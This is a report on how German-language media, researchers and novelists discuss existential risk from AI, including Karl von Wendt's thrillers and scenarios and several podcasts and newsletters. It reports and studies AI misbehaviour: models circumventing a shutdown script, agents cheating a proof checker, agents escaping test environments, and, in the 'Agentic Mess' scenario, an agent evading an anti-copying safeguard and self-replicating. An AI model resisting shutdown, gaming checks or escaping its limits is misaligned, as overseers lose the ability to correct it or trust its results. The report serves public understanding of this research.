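# German-language online media and communities on AI existential risk

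## What is meant by AI existential risk, and who discusses it in German?

The existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI, in German *künstliche Intelligenz* or KI) is the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and kills everyone, or leaves people alive with no say in their future. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it, mostly in English, for more than twenty years. In German it long remained a subject for science fiction. That changed with ChatGPT and its rivals, as Reinhard Heil, a researcher in Karlsruhe, observed when he interviewed the novelist Karl von Wendt for a journal of technology assessment, the study of how technologies affect society. Their interview, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (Heil and von Wendt 2024), covers most of the topics in the German discussion, and the two disagree about many of them.

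This report covers Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland. About 95 million people worldwide speak German as their first language. Roughly 88 million of them live in these three countries, with some 74 million in Germany, 8 million in Austria and 5 million in Switzerland, where German is the main language of about 62% of residents. Estimates of second-language speakers worldwide range from 10 to 25 million.

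### The terms and their German equivalents

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a tyranny that nobody could ever remove, even if everyone survived, but excludes a conventional world war, however many people it kills, because humanity could recover. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, conceded that the phrase is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better choice because everybody understands it. The German *existenzielles Risiko* sounds familiar but can mislead, because in everyday German *existenziell* often refers to a livelihood, and *Existenzangst* is usually the fear of losing one's income.

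*Superintelligenz* is an AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, in German *allgemeine KI*) is less capable and roughly matches humans in all areas. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 academic papers on the subject in *AI going rogue?* and complain that the literature defines AGI badly. Von Wendt does not think the comparison with humans matters much. In his view, a system could get out of control if it planned over long periods and manipulated people or technical systems better than any human can, even if it could not fry an egg.

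The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Von Wendt translates it as *Zielangleichungs-Problem* but calls the term clumsy; the English word *Alignment* is also common in German. At the Science Media Center's August briefing for journalists, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group in Tübingen, gave the example of a model asked to solve a task without going online. An aligned model follows the instruction as it was meant and does not look for a way online that nobody has blocked. Geiping added that there is no single alignment, because a model could conform to many different value systems.

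The central worry is *Kontrollverlust*, or loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, concentrate on cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They consider systems that actively undermine oversight and set aside the passive variant, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such scenarios may involve one system or many, and may be accidental or intentional. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as the risks that arise when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.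 This definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so *Kontrollverlust* in a German text about EU law may refer to something much less final than extinction.

The word *Sicherheit* is also ambiguous, because it means both "safety" and "security". At the Science Media Center's briefing, the moderator used it both for a model's refusal of harmful requests and for the protection of source code against theft. A German reader who sees the term *KI-Sicherheit* therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether the subject is hacking, hallucinations or human extinction.

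### The argument in four steps

The case for taking a permanent loss of control seriously has four steps, and von Wendt went through all of them in the interview.

It starts with an AI that pursues a goal. Von Wendt's condition is that the system can make plans using a complex model of the world that includes itself; it need not be conscious. In early 2024 he thought that GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading chatbots, did not yet meet this condition. By August 2026, the moderator of the Science Media Center's briefing took it as given that language models act as agents on the internet, and that some had bypassed security measures and gone online unnoticed to solve test tasks.

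Second, almost any goal gives such a system reasons to avoid shutdown and gain influence. It will not reach its goal if someone switches it off or replaces that goal with another, and power and resources help with nearly any goal. Von Wendt calls these intermediate aims *instrumentelle Ziele*. The claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones is known in English as instrumental convergence.

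The third step is that nobody knows how to specify a goal without gaps. Von Wendt compares the problem to Goethe's *Zauberlehrling*, in which a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, and to having a house built. The client has to say exactly what he wants, the builder has his own interests, and defects may show only years later. All three difficulties get worse with an AI, which people understand less well than a builder and cannot take to court. If a goal leaves out something important, an AI pursuing that goal may also push the omitted thing to an extreme. For example, nearly every goal is easier to reach with more computing power, and an AI that kept adding server farms without limit could overheat the planet.

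Experiments illustrate this third step on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The evaluators had rewarded answers that seemed correct to them, which was only a stand-in for what they wanted. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, so it had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right.

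The fourth step, which follows from these premises, is that a sufficiently capable system could resist correction. Von Wendt suggests it might outwit the people trying to stop it, or spread through technical infrastructure like a virus until nobody could remove it. If its goal was wrong, it would then keep pursuing it. Bengio and colleagues add that, besides the capability and propensity to undermine control, a system needs an environment that gives it the opportunity, for example through access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Popular versions of the argument tend to skip this condition.

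### Where sceptics part company

The most frequent objection is to the words "sufficiently capable". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning whether they agreed with a list of statements. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The differences between these figures are small, and the sample is weak because about nine in ten of those invited did not reply. The survey also predates the agents of 2026, which may have changed opinions on how far away AGI is. Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, so some of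 them may have been rejecting an argument they had not heard.

Academic critics in the German-speaking countries object to the same step in the argument. Bareis and colleagues, who work in Karlsruhe and Fribourg, Switzerland, find that authors jump from existing AI to AGI or superintelligence without showing how one would become the other, and that they treat growing capability as a given, as if chips, money and politics did not limit it.

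In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to the move from the second step to the fourth, an objection that would apply even if very capable systems arrived tomorrow. Thorstad grants that staying switched on helps with many goals. But an AI may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, which can count against resisting them. An existential catastrophe would also prevent an AI from achieving a great many of the goals it might have. The conclusion that a system would fight shutdown even when its actions were about to cause such a catastrophe therefore requires an assumption about what it values and how strongly. Those who find the risk argument convincing do make that assumption. They usually base it on the third step, reasoning that if nobody can specify a goal without gaps, nobody can count on an AI's goals including respect for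 human wishes.

Thorstad also discusses the most thorough experiment on the question, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which almost always complied once told that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad considers this very different from a system resisting shutdown in a catastrophe, since no harm depended on the task. The experiment does show that a system can keep itself running without being asked to, which is the part of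 the argument that sounds most like science fiction.

### Other risks under the same name

Von Wendt runs a blog called KI-Risiken.de ("AI risks"), a name that could cover any risk from AI, not only existential ones. The same ambiguity led to a misunderstanding early in the interview, when von Wendt said that hardly anyone in Germany takes the subject seriously. Heil objected that technology assessment institutes, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations had all studied AI risks intensively. Von Wendt replied that he had meant existential risks, and Heil agreed that these get less attention.

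The term *KI-Risiken* usually covers much more than loss of control, including breaches of privacy, discrimination by software that sorts job applicants or patients, disinformation, and job losses. These harms affect particular people, many are already happening, and researchers can count cases. *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, an account by Koch, Paaßen and Herbert of a workshop in Bielefeld, contrasts them with catastrophic risks, which have never materialised and so are hard to estimate, and about which scientists disagree widely. It also reports that both camps at the workshop could agree on the advice to stop scaling up AI models massively for now and work on smaller, specialised ones. Von Wendt recommends much the same.

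The boundary is not perfectly clean, because somebody could use AI to build a biological weapon and kill a vast number of people without any system slipping out of control. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, therefore lists that danger under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The 2026 edition is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out privacy, bias, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered and which a German reader might expect under the heading of AI safety.

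### The people involved

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do so, and several local AI safety groups grew out of local effective altruism groups. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP, is hostile to the movement. In *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, it argues that billionaires connected to effective altruism started the debate with hundreds of millions of dollars. It also blames longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority, for pushing present needs aside. The four-step argument does not depend on longtermism, however. Von Wendt feared in 2024 that the critical phase could begin within the decade, in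 which case the people at risk are already alive.

The AI safety community is the international network of researchers, organisers and volunteers who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Von Wendt counts himself part of it and uses its English name when speaking German. Its working language is English, including for members in Tübingen or Berlin. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen supplied one of the chapter leads for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Germany and Switzerland each nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel, but Austria is not among the countries listed.

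Several groups address a German-speaking public on AI existential risk. News media take up the subject when a prominent warning or report appears, as in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers loss of control alongside faulty code and the job prospects of newcomers to creative work. Institutional critics examine the claims or dispute the priorities. They include the organisation AlgorithmWatch and the Karlsruhe institute ITAS, whose federally funded project *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* ran from 2024 to 2025. Campaigners such as PauseAI Germany want governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Local groups bring together students and professionals who want to learn about the problem or work on it. Channels and podcasts explain the argument or pass on views from abroad, as acTVism (2025) did with a German transcript of an interview in which a researcher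 warns that superhuman AI would kill us all. Novelists write thrillers about the subject, including von Wendt, who publishes as Karl Olsberg.

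## What do novelists contribute to the discussion?

Karl von Wendt wrote his doctorate on AI in 1988, nineteen years before he published a novel on the subject as Karl Olsberg. According to his website, his thesis dealt with expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists, and he went on to found start-ups in the field. A biography on the bookseller AbeBooks' site, *Karl Olsberg*, lists three start-ups, one of which the business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* chose as "Start-up of the Year 2000". In a reply to a post about failure on the Effective Altruism Forum, von Wendt listed four unsuccessful start-ups, three novels that never found a publisher, more than a hundred board games that only family and friends had played, and a YouTube channel with 238 followers after a year of weekly videos.

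Von Wendt was 47 when his fourth novel found a publisher. *Das System* (2007), about an AI that gets out of control, became a national bestseller. In *VIRTUA* (2023), a post on the English-language forum LessWrong, he admitted that at the time he had no idea how that could really happen. By then he had published more than 50 books, including several for children. In 2022 he took part in the AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on safety problems in teams, and came away expecting AGI much sooner than before.

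Von Wendt addresses German readers through the blog KI-Risiken.de and a YouTube channel, and the AI safety community through English posts on LessWrong. In several of these posts, he responds to people who take the danger lightly, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta. In another, he starts from the idea that a chatbot is a fictional persona selected by the underlying language model, and asks what an evaluation then really tests. He told Heil that he sees himself as an *Aufklärer*, someone who informs the public, and would not necessarily call himself an activist.

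### The case he put to Heil

In their 2024 interview, Heil and von Wendt discussed Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI assigned to make paper clips escapes control. Heil asked whether the technology of the time justified such ideas or whether they were science fiction. Von Wendt called the example deliberately exaggerated and said his argument came from decision theory and principal-agent theory, not from the technology. Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies what goes wrong when one party acts on behalf of another. If he is right, the core of his case should still hold after two and a half years, and only his remarks about particular systems should be out of date. That is mostly true, with one important exception.

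Von Wendt defines an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can counteract or get round all measures people take to correct or prevent those decisions. This is a demanding definition. In September 2026, Tim Stockhausen's *100 KI-Agenten von Google*, on the engineering news site ingenieur.de, described an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 AI agents mathematical proofs to work on. One agent found a gap in the checking system, and 27 minutes later the agents had cheated their way through every remaining task. Other agents exposed the cheating but could not stop it. The episode would meet von Wendt's definition only if the people in charge had also been unable to stop it. He argues from theory because by the time anyone observed a clear case, it would be too late to act.

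The Google experiment also illustrates one part of von Wendt's comparison with hiring a builder, the difficulty of checking the work, because the agents passed the check without doing the task. The builder's conflict of interest is a less convincing analogy, since a builder wants to make money before he meets the client, while an AI need not start out wanting anything. The comparison also leaves out that contracts, inspectors and courts keep most builders roughly honest. Von Wendt replies that nobody can sue an AI, which is true, but people can sue the company that made it. That remedy fails only if the damage is too great to compensate, and von Wendt has not yet shown that it would be.

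The conflict of interest therefore has to come from instrumental goals, and Heil pressed him on whether an AI would first have to develop goals of its own. Von Wendt said that any goal would do. Once a system pursues a goal and can include itself in its plans, he thinks a conflict with its owners is almost inevitable. This also answers an objection that is still common. In hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), an interview on a humanist news site, the neuroinformatics researcher Christoph von der Malsburg argues that machines without roots in a physical and social world cannot develop real autonomy. He may be right, but an AI that only pursues goals set by its users would still have a reason to avoid being switched off before it had finished. The claim that conflict is almost inevitable is harder to defend against Thorstad's objection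 that an AI may have other goals that count against resisting shutdown.

Von Wendt also told Heil that, although he was no superintelligence, he could take nearly any goal and describe an extreme way of achieving it that would destroy humanity's future. This shows that such solutions exist, but not that a system would choose one. On the Effective Altruism Forum, von Wendt explained why he expects the worst even from small errors. He compared an AI that nobody can correct to a rocket without steering, aimed at Jupiter's moon Europa, which would miss by a vast distance if it were even slightly off course at the start. He would call an AI fully aligned even if it needed a correction now and then, as long as people could make that correction, as they could with a rocket they can steer in flight. So for him the precision of the original goal matters only if correction is impossible. He very much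 doubts that anyone can build a system that stays open to correction, but that is a judgement about engineering that the theory he appeals to does not settle.

The exception is his claim that specialised AI is enough. His favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He told Heil that such systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems without developing instrumental goals, and that we do not really need "universal geniuses", which are merely more practical and commercially attractive. He conceded that someone could misuse AlphaFold to design biological weapons. Even in 2024, his claim about social problems was little more than an assertion, since most of them lack the kind of correct answer that researchers can check in a laboratory, as they can with protein folding. His claim about science has since become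 much harder to defend. On the same engineering site, Dominik Hochwarth reported in September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a possible singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though the headline made this conditional on the proof holding. A specialised program might have got as far, but anyone who now proposes giving up general systems has to explain why society should forgo the chance of such results, and not just a more practical tool.

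That means his support for a moratorium involves a greater sacrifice than it seemed to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause never happened. Von Wendt supports such demands because he welcomes anything that slows what he calls a race across a minefield. He wants development of general AI to stop until people understand it better and know how to control it. He argues that beyond some level of capability, nobody can predict whether a general AI might become uncontrollable, and that nobody knows where that level is. This is a good reason for caution, but it also means that nobody could say when a moratorium should end. He recognises this problem and wants research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for uncontrollability, so that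 governments and companies can agree on "red lines".

The AI agents of 2026 pursue long plans, which GPT-4 and Gemini did not yet do when von Wendt spoke to Heil, but they have not escaped human control in the permanent way he fears. This is some evidence that agency alone is not enough, so his argument now depends mainly on his other condition, superhuman skill at manipulation.

Von Wendt's forecast that a critical phase could begin within the decade is still unresolved. In support, he pointed to Yoshua Bengio, who in 2022 expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years and a year later expected it in 5 to 20. The arrival of agents fits an early date better than a late one, but a forecast that a phase *could* begin is difficult to refute. Von Wendt says people should prepare for the possibility even if his timing is wrong.

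*Let's Talk AI with Science Fiction Author Karl von Wendt* (von Wendt and Steffen, 2026) is an eleven-page interview in a volume of conversations about AI. According to the volume's *Preface* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025), Barbara Steffen filmed 23 of the interviews at a conference, held five more online, and also put her questions to two chatbots. The editors' overview, *Let's Talk AI* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025), describes a book from 2023 as having appeared "just last year", so the conversations probably took place no later than 2024, too early to include von Wendt's views on the agents of 2026.

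The overview shows where von Wendt stands among academics. He repeats his call for red lines and names two main threats, the rush to build AGI and the lack of understanding of how it works. He also warns that people trust chatbots too much because chatbots phrase false information so well, and he asks how to treat an AI that might be conscious. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi also wants to slow down. The biopsychologist Onur Güntürkün rejects the idea of machines taking over and worries instead about people exploiting each other with AI. In a questionnaire with just over 40 responses from people at the conference, half thought that AI was likely to surpass human capabilities, but optimists about the future outnumbered pessimists by 42% to 22%. Von Wendt was therefore not unusual there in expecting very capable AI, but he was more unusual in what he expected it to do.

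### *Virtua*

Von Wendt's 2023 novel *Virtua* turns much of this argument into a thriller. Daniel, a psychologist, gets an unexpected job offer from the Berlin subsidiary of Mental Systems, a leading global technology company. The workplace appears friendly, but he finds enormous pressure there, because the company is racing its rivals to build the first AGI and seems to be ahead with an AI called Virtua. Some of the staff doubt that the management should trust it. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, and the head of the AI safety team disappears. Daniel tries to find out what happened. The German paperback is subtitled *KI – Kontrolle ist Illusion* ("AI: control is an illusion") and has 379 pages, according to the bibliographic database Author Wars. Von Wendt translated the book into English himself and announced it on LessWrong, where readers gave him feedback.

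One of them particularly liked how competition leads the head of the project to cut back on safety step by step. A novel can show this better than a diagram because the reader sees each concession while it still looks reasonable. In another strand of the plot, the AI uses the name Juna to manipulate Jerry emotionally. Shortly before von Wendt posted his announcement, another LessWrong user had described how a chatbot "hacked" his mind in a similar way, and von Wendt recommended that account to his readers as a real example.

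Two readers noticed the same hole in the plot. Juna talks to Jerry before the company has released her to the public, but the novel doesn't explain how she reached him or why, if she could, she didn't copy herself to the internet. Von Wendt answered that he had not thought it through, that it could be regarded as a logical flaw, and that he had since come up with an explanation for a revised version. The slip matters because the real-world argument about AI risk depends on the same step. Bengio and colleagues insist that a system also needs an opportunity to escape, and von Wendt gave Juna one without noticing that he had not explained it.

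A third reader objected that the most reasonable characters call the alignment problem unsolvable, which might discourage people from working on it. Von Wendt replied that the book was deliberately pessimistic and that his characters' opinions were not necessarily his own. He is deeply sceptical that anyone can prove an uncontrollable AI to be beneficial, but does not call it impossible. He thinks that not building such an AI is a much easier way to avoid a catastrophe than solving alignment, and that the burden of proof lies with those who claim to know how to make AGI safe. The subtitle of the German edition contains none of these qualifications, and readers have to turn to the long afterword for his view of the real problem.

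This may be why he told Heil that he would not regard the book as *Aufklärungsmaterial*, or educational material. The novel is meant mainly to entertain, not to predict the future. At best it makes people think and leads one or two of them to look up the risks, for which he provides the blog. On his English website, Olsberg goes further, calling *Virtua* "a serious warning about the dangers ahead of us". The two descriptions are compatible, since a book can warn people of a danger without teaching them how it works, but the emphasis shifts with the audience.

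### A takeover as text and video

Von Wendt has also written scenarios, which have a plot but hardly any characters and are meant to be more realistic than a thriller. He led a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp that set out to develop detailed "failure stories". The first, *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), appeared on LessWrong and as a YouTube video with an artificial voice.

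It starts with thousands of specialised agents that volunteers build on top of language models and connect with one another. A small group wants to create an agent that improves itself. The agent's goal is to raise its average score in tests such as playing chess, solving maths problems and captioning images. It cannot change the language model it uses, but it can rewrite the sequence of instructions it sends to that model. As precautions, the developers test the agent in a closed environment and add a routine to prevent it from running several copies of itself. Then they connect it to the other agents, and its scores rise.

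The next day a developer finds far more test results than one agent could have produced. The agent had tried to copy itself so that the copies could share the work and try out different strategies. Each time, the routine had returned an error, which the agent treated as a bug and got around with the help of another language model. The developer switches off the server, but new results keep arriving from copies elsewhere. This happens in a section called "The spirits that we summoned…", an allusion to Goethe's *Zauberlehrling*, which von Wendt later used with Heil as well.

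From then on the countermeasures make things worse. Detectors delete the copies that are easy to recognise, so the elusive ones multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. When companies shut down language models, agents save copies of them in advance. They compete for servers. Supply chains collapse and cities lose power. The blackouts hurt the agents too, and one of the strongest offers to help restore order. Desperate people accept. The economy recovers, the agent helps to cure diseases, and many believe it must be good because it is so clever. Safety experts suspect that it is still trying to improve its test scores, and most people ridicule them. The authors believe that humanity would die out, but chose not to describe this in gruesome detail.

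The story explains instrumental goals very well. The agent never hates anyone, and it copies itself to get better scores, a goal any developer might have given it. As a forecast, the story depends on a long chain of assumptions, some of which von Wendt's team lists. The network of agents has to become a success, no leading company can develop an AGI first, and an agent that changes only its instructions has to get remarkably far. Daniel Kokotajlo, an American forecaster who commented on the story, thought that the best systems would always be in the big laboratories and that the freely available models of the time were too weak for such a process. Von Wendt agreed. His team had picked the scenario because few people had described it in detail, not because it was the most likely.

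The researcher Stuart Armstrong made a simpler criticism, recommending that the authors label the story as fiction from the start. The story is written like a report and takes sixteen minutes to read, and the note that it is not a prediction comes only at the end.

The scenario may also flatter the developers it portrays, who discuss the dangers, build in a safeguard and warn everybody when it fails. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay on a mirror of LessWrong, argues that people in AI safety pay too little attention to failures caused by incompetence. Its example comes from OpenAI, where a programming error reversed the reward signal of a language model during training. Evaluators had given sexually explicit texts very low ratings, so the model learned to produce as many of them as possible. The team was asleep during the training run and noticed only after it had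 finished. A novelist would probably hesitate to use such an error, because readers expect a disaster to have a weightier cause.

The team's second story, *A Friendly Face*, is set in 2026, when a company called MegaAI is close to winning the race for AGI with a perfect virtual assistant. Kokotajlo has become known as the lead author of another scenario, *AI 2027*, which has two possible endings. The Free University of Berlin introduces it to a German audience in FU Berlin's *AI 2027*, describing the scenario as realistic and meant to start an informed debate, not to cause panic. Von Wendt's team had used almost the same disclaimer two years earlier.

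### Two other bestselling authors

Frank Schätzing has a far larger readership than von Wendt. In 2018 he published *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings*, a thriller about a Californian company whose AI outgrows its makers. In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, *AI creates space for empathy* (2018), he described the alignment problem four years before ChatGPT, saying his biggest fear was that AI "will become smarter than we are but will not act in our best interest". But he also hoped that AI would leave people more time for their humanity. When the interviewer asked whether a self-aware machine might dominate us, he said that self-awareness would not necessarily be a bad thing and that, for the time being, he assumed the programmers would succeed. He shares von Wendt's fear but not his conclusion. The interviewer's question is typical of conversations with novelists about the subject. It moves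 the discussion towards film robots, although von Wendt's argument does not require self-awareness.

Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand* (2017) is a satire set in a country where algorithms run nearly everything, and it includes a passage on superintelligence. In 2023 the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, built a podcast series around the novel. In one episode, the presenter Jöran Muuß-Merholz played the passage and pointed out that all the intelligences in the novel have bodies, whereas an AI need not be a robot. He then asked the journalist Eva Wolfangel whether superintelligence was science fiction, a conspiracy theory, something very remote, or something people could discuss realistically in 2023. In another episode, the author Thomas Ramge described the novel as satire and said that AI was making a considerable leap but was nothing fundamentally new.

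Kling does not argue for a position in these episodes. Other people use his book to start a conversation, and they may conclude that there is little to worry about. He is therefore of little help to von Wendt, but perhaps more useful to teachers, because people can discuss a joke about a godlike computer without having to believe in one.

### Explanation and dismissal

The German science fiction author Karlheinz Steinmüller called the genre "a unique medium for discussing science and technology". Määttä, Bodén and Godhe quote him in *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work* and think science fiction can connect researchers with the public, though they also note growing concern about how recent works portray AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, von Wendt gave a more specific reason for using science fiction: people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and the only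 examples of an AI catastrophe come from science fiction films. A better story might at least give them a better example. The agent in *Agentic Mess* helps everyone and is popular for it, which is much closer to the actual worry than a robot with a gun.

It is unclear whether such stories convince anybody. The comments under the announcement of *Virtua* are enthusiastic, but they come from a forum whose members had mostly heard the argument before. One reader wrote that the novel had "reignited" existing fears, and another enjoyed a worldview so similar to their own. The second reader planned to recommend it to people who were interested but not yet ready for technical texts. They had already tried an English story, *Clippy*, but everyone had only skimmed it. This is a plausible use for a thriller, but the reader had not yet tried it with *Virtua*. Von Wendt doubted very much that the book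 would have a large impact, because other authors with many more readers were writing similar ones.

The obvious disadvantage is that fiction makes the danger easier to dismiss. In an interview in the Austrian magazine Profil, *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), the interviewer mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said AI models could get out of control, and used the term science fiction in the next sentence. The association is old. TU Dresden (2023) traces ideas about thinking machines back to Pygmalion, the Golem and Frankenstein's creature, and observes that since the early modern period such stories have alternated between the obedient servant and the revolt of the machines. A German reader who hears of an AI that resists its makers already knows the story from fiction, and may therefore assume that this case is invented too.

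For von Wendt this is also a personal problem, since he earns his living from such plots. Heil introduced him as a science fiction author before asking whether the paper clip example was science fiction. The Karlsruhe project on uncontrollable AI later examined the warnings themselves as stories. A 2025 talk that ITAS lists among its results was intended to examine the "tacit assumptions" and rhetorical foundations of narratives about existential risk. A list of assumptions like the one at the end of *Agentic Mess* partly addresses the problem of tacit assumptions by giving critics a place to start, but a thriller rarely has room for such a list.

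Some people in effective altruism have the opposite worry, that readers might take the story too seriously. Before *Virtua* appeared, a member of the forum urged von Wendt not to publish it until people who had thought about these questions had read the manuscript, because a popular book about the power of AGI could tempt more companies and governments to build one. He agreed to show the manuscript to the AI safety community and translated it into English partly for that purpose. But he thought it naive to stay silent. He wrote that anyone able to build such a system was probably already trying, and that it had perhaps been too late to keep the idea quiet since Arthur C. Clarke wrote *2001*.

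## Which channels, podcasts and newsletters cover the subject, and how many people do they reach?

Between 9 September and 22 October 2026, at least six German-language newsletters, podcasts and interviews discussed whether AI could wipe out humanity. They were reacting to events abroad. *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* (2026), a podcast episode from Übermedien, a website that reviews the work of journalists, mentions three of these events in its introduction. In July, AI agents had hacked another platform without anyone asking them to. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the UN Security Council about their own technology, and a former Anthropic researcher had said that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

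Most of the six were single items from outlets that usually cover other topics. They probably reached people who had never looked for information on AI existential risk, but their number is hard to estimate because few German outlets publish audience figures and the published figures measure different things.

### Outlets devoted to AI risk

The clearest example is Karl von Wendt's YouTube channel, together with his blog KI-Risiken.de. Von Wendt says on his LessWrong profile that he makes videos about AI risks in German, but the channel uses his pen name and presents him as an author, so its subscribers may be interested in AI, his thrillers or his children's books. He endorses the warning about AI risks, and the channel lets him make the case without an interviewer.

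The only audience figure is the 238 followers that von Wendt listed among his failures. Assuming he meant this channel, the figure is from its first year, and the channel may have grown a good deal since. It suggests that a bestselling novelist's readers do not automatically follow him to YouTube.

German speakers can also hear the full case that AI is an existential risk from foreign guests. acTVism's *Forscher warnt* (2025) is the transcript of the journalist Lee Fang's interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for the programme *System Update*. Soares endorses the warning in its strongest form, and Fang, a friendly host, recommended that everybody order the book. acTVism is a political outlet that does not specialise in AI, and it cautions readers that the transcript may not match the original word for word.

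### AI news and newsletters

Of these German outlets, a YouTube channel that teaches people how to use AI claims the largest audience. Johannes and Timothy, who run it, call themselves Germany's number one YouTubers on the subject. In *Digitale Profis*, a profile on the careers site Golem Karrierewelt, they say that more than 130,000 people are learning about AI from their videos, but they don't explain whether this means subscribers, viewers or something else. They promise plain language and practical help with everyday life and work, so their audience may not be looking for videos about extinction.

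The newsletter AInauten comes closer to the subject. Its 9 September item, *Will it kill off humanity?* (AInauten News, 2026), summarises warnings from industry insiders and the growing pressure for curbs on superintelligence. It leaves open whether superintelligence is really more dangerous than nuclear weapons. AInauten states how many sources it used, in this case one. Relying on one source is normal for a newsletter, but it means that readers can receive the same article through several newsletters and mistake it for several independent reports.

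*KS Pulse*, an offshoot of the German podcast *Knowledge Science*, is even more automated. Two people choose the news items, and software writes the script and produces the audio. The makers warn that they cannot always guarantee accuracy. Knowledge Science's *Thinking Through AI The Balance Between Innovation and Risk*, the English version of one edition, covers a comparison of AI companies' safety policies by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. It combines this with a survey in which office workers reported making less effort to think critically when they used AI. Neither source is about the likelihood of extinction, but the comparison covers what companies promise to do about severe risks.

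Superintelligence can also come up in technology news as a political joke. In *Edamus Harry (mit Dennis Horn)*, an episode of heise's podcast *Haken dran*, Karlmeier spent about nine minutes on a 300-word agreement between Donald Trump and the AI companies that was only morally binding. Karlmeier called it a "Freiwilliges Soziales Bla", a pun on the voluntary social year that many young Germans do after school. The next item, on the renaming of AI, took its title from a Swiss short story about a man who renames everything until nobody can understand him.

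*Superintelligenz vs. KI-Apokalypse* (Pfeiffer, 2026) reports that on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake and that people should say "superintelligence" instead. It adds that the State Department then instructed its staff by email to change their vocabulary. If *Superintelligenz* can now mean any chatbot, a German programme with the word in its title may not be about superintelligence in the original sense.

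### Discussion podcasts

Stefan Pfeiffer's article accompanies an episode of *#9vor9*, the podcast he hosts with Lars Basche. The two discussed press reports without a guest. In the first minute, Basche asked whether this would be their last episode, since AI was about to wipe out humanity. Pfeiffer describes himself as the more relaxed of the two and says he was already arguing in 2016 against demonising AI.

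Basche took the warning more seriously. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for alignment at Anthropic, had put the risk that AI wipes out humanity at more than ten percent. Basche asked listeners to imagine the head of Airbus presenting a new aircraft and giving it a ten percent chance of crashing. Nobody would buy it or get on board. The comparison makes the number easy to grasp, but Airbus can test aircraft and count crashes, while Hubinger was estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The comparison is also too mild, because passengers can refuse to fly but people can't opt out of a risk to all of humanity.

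Pfeiffer thinks the *Terminator* films dominate the headlines but HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, is the better image. HAL has to complete its mission and must not deceive the crew, but these goals conflict, and it kills the astronauts because they are in the way. Pfeiffer sees the same pattern in the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He writes that the agents were not evil but ignored every boundary in trying to finish their task. This is more or less the second step of the argument for existential risk, although Pfeiffer is the more sceptical of the two hosts.

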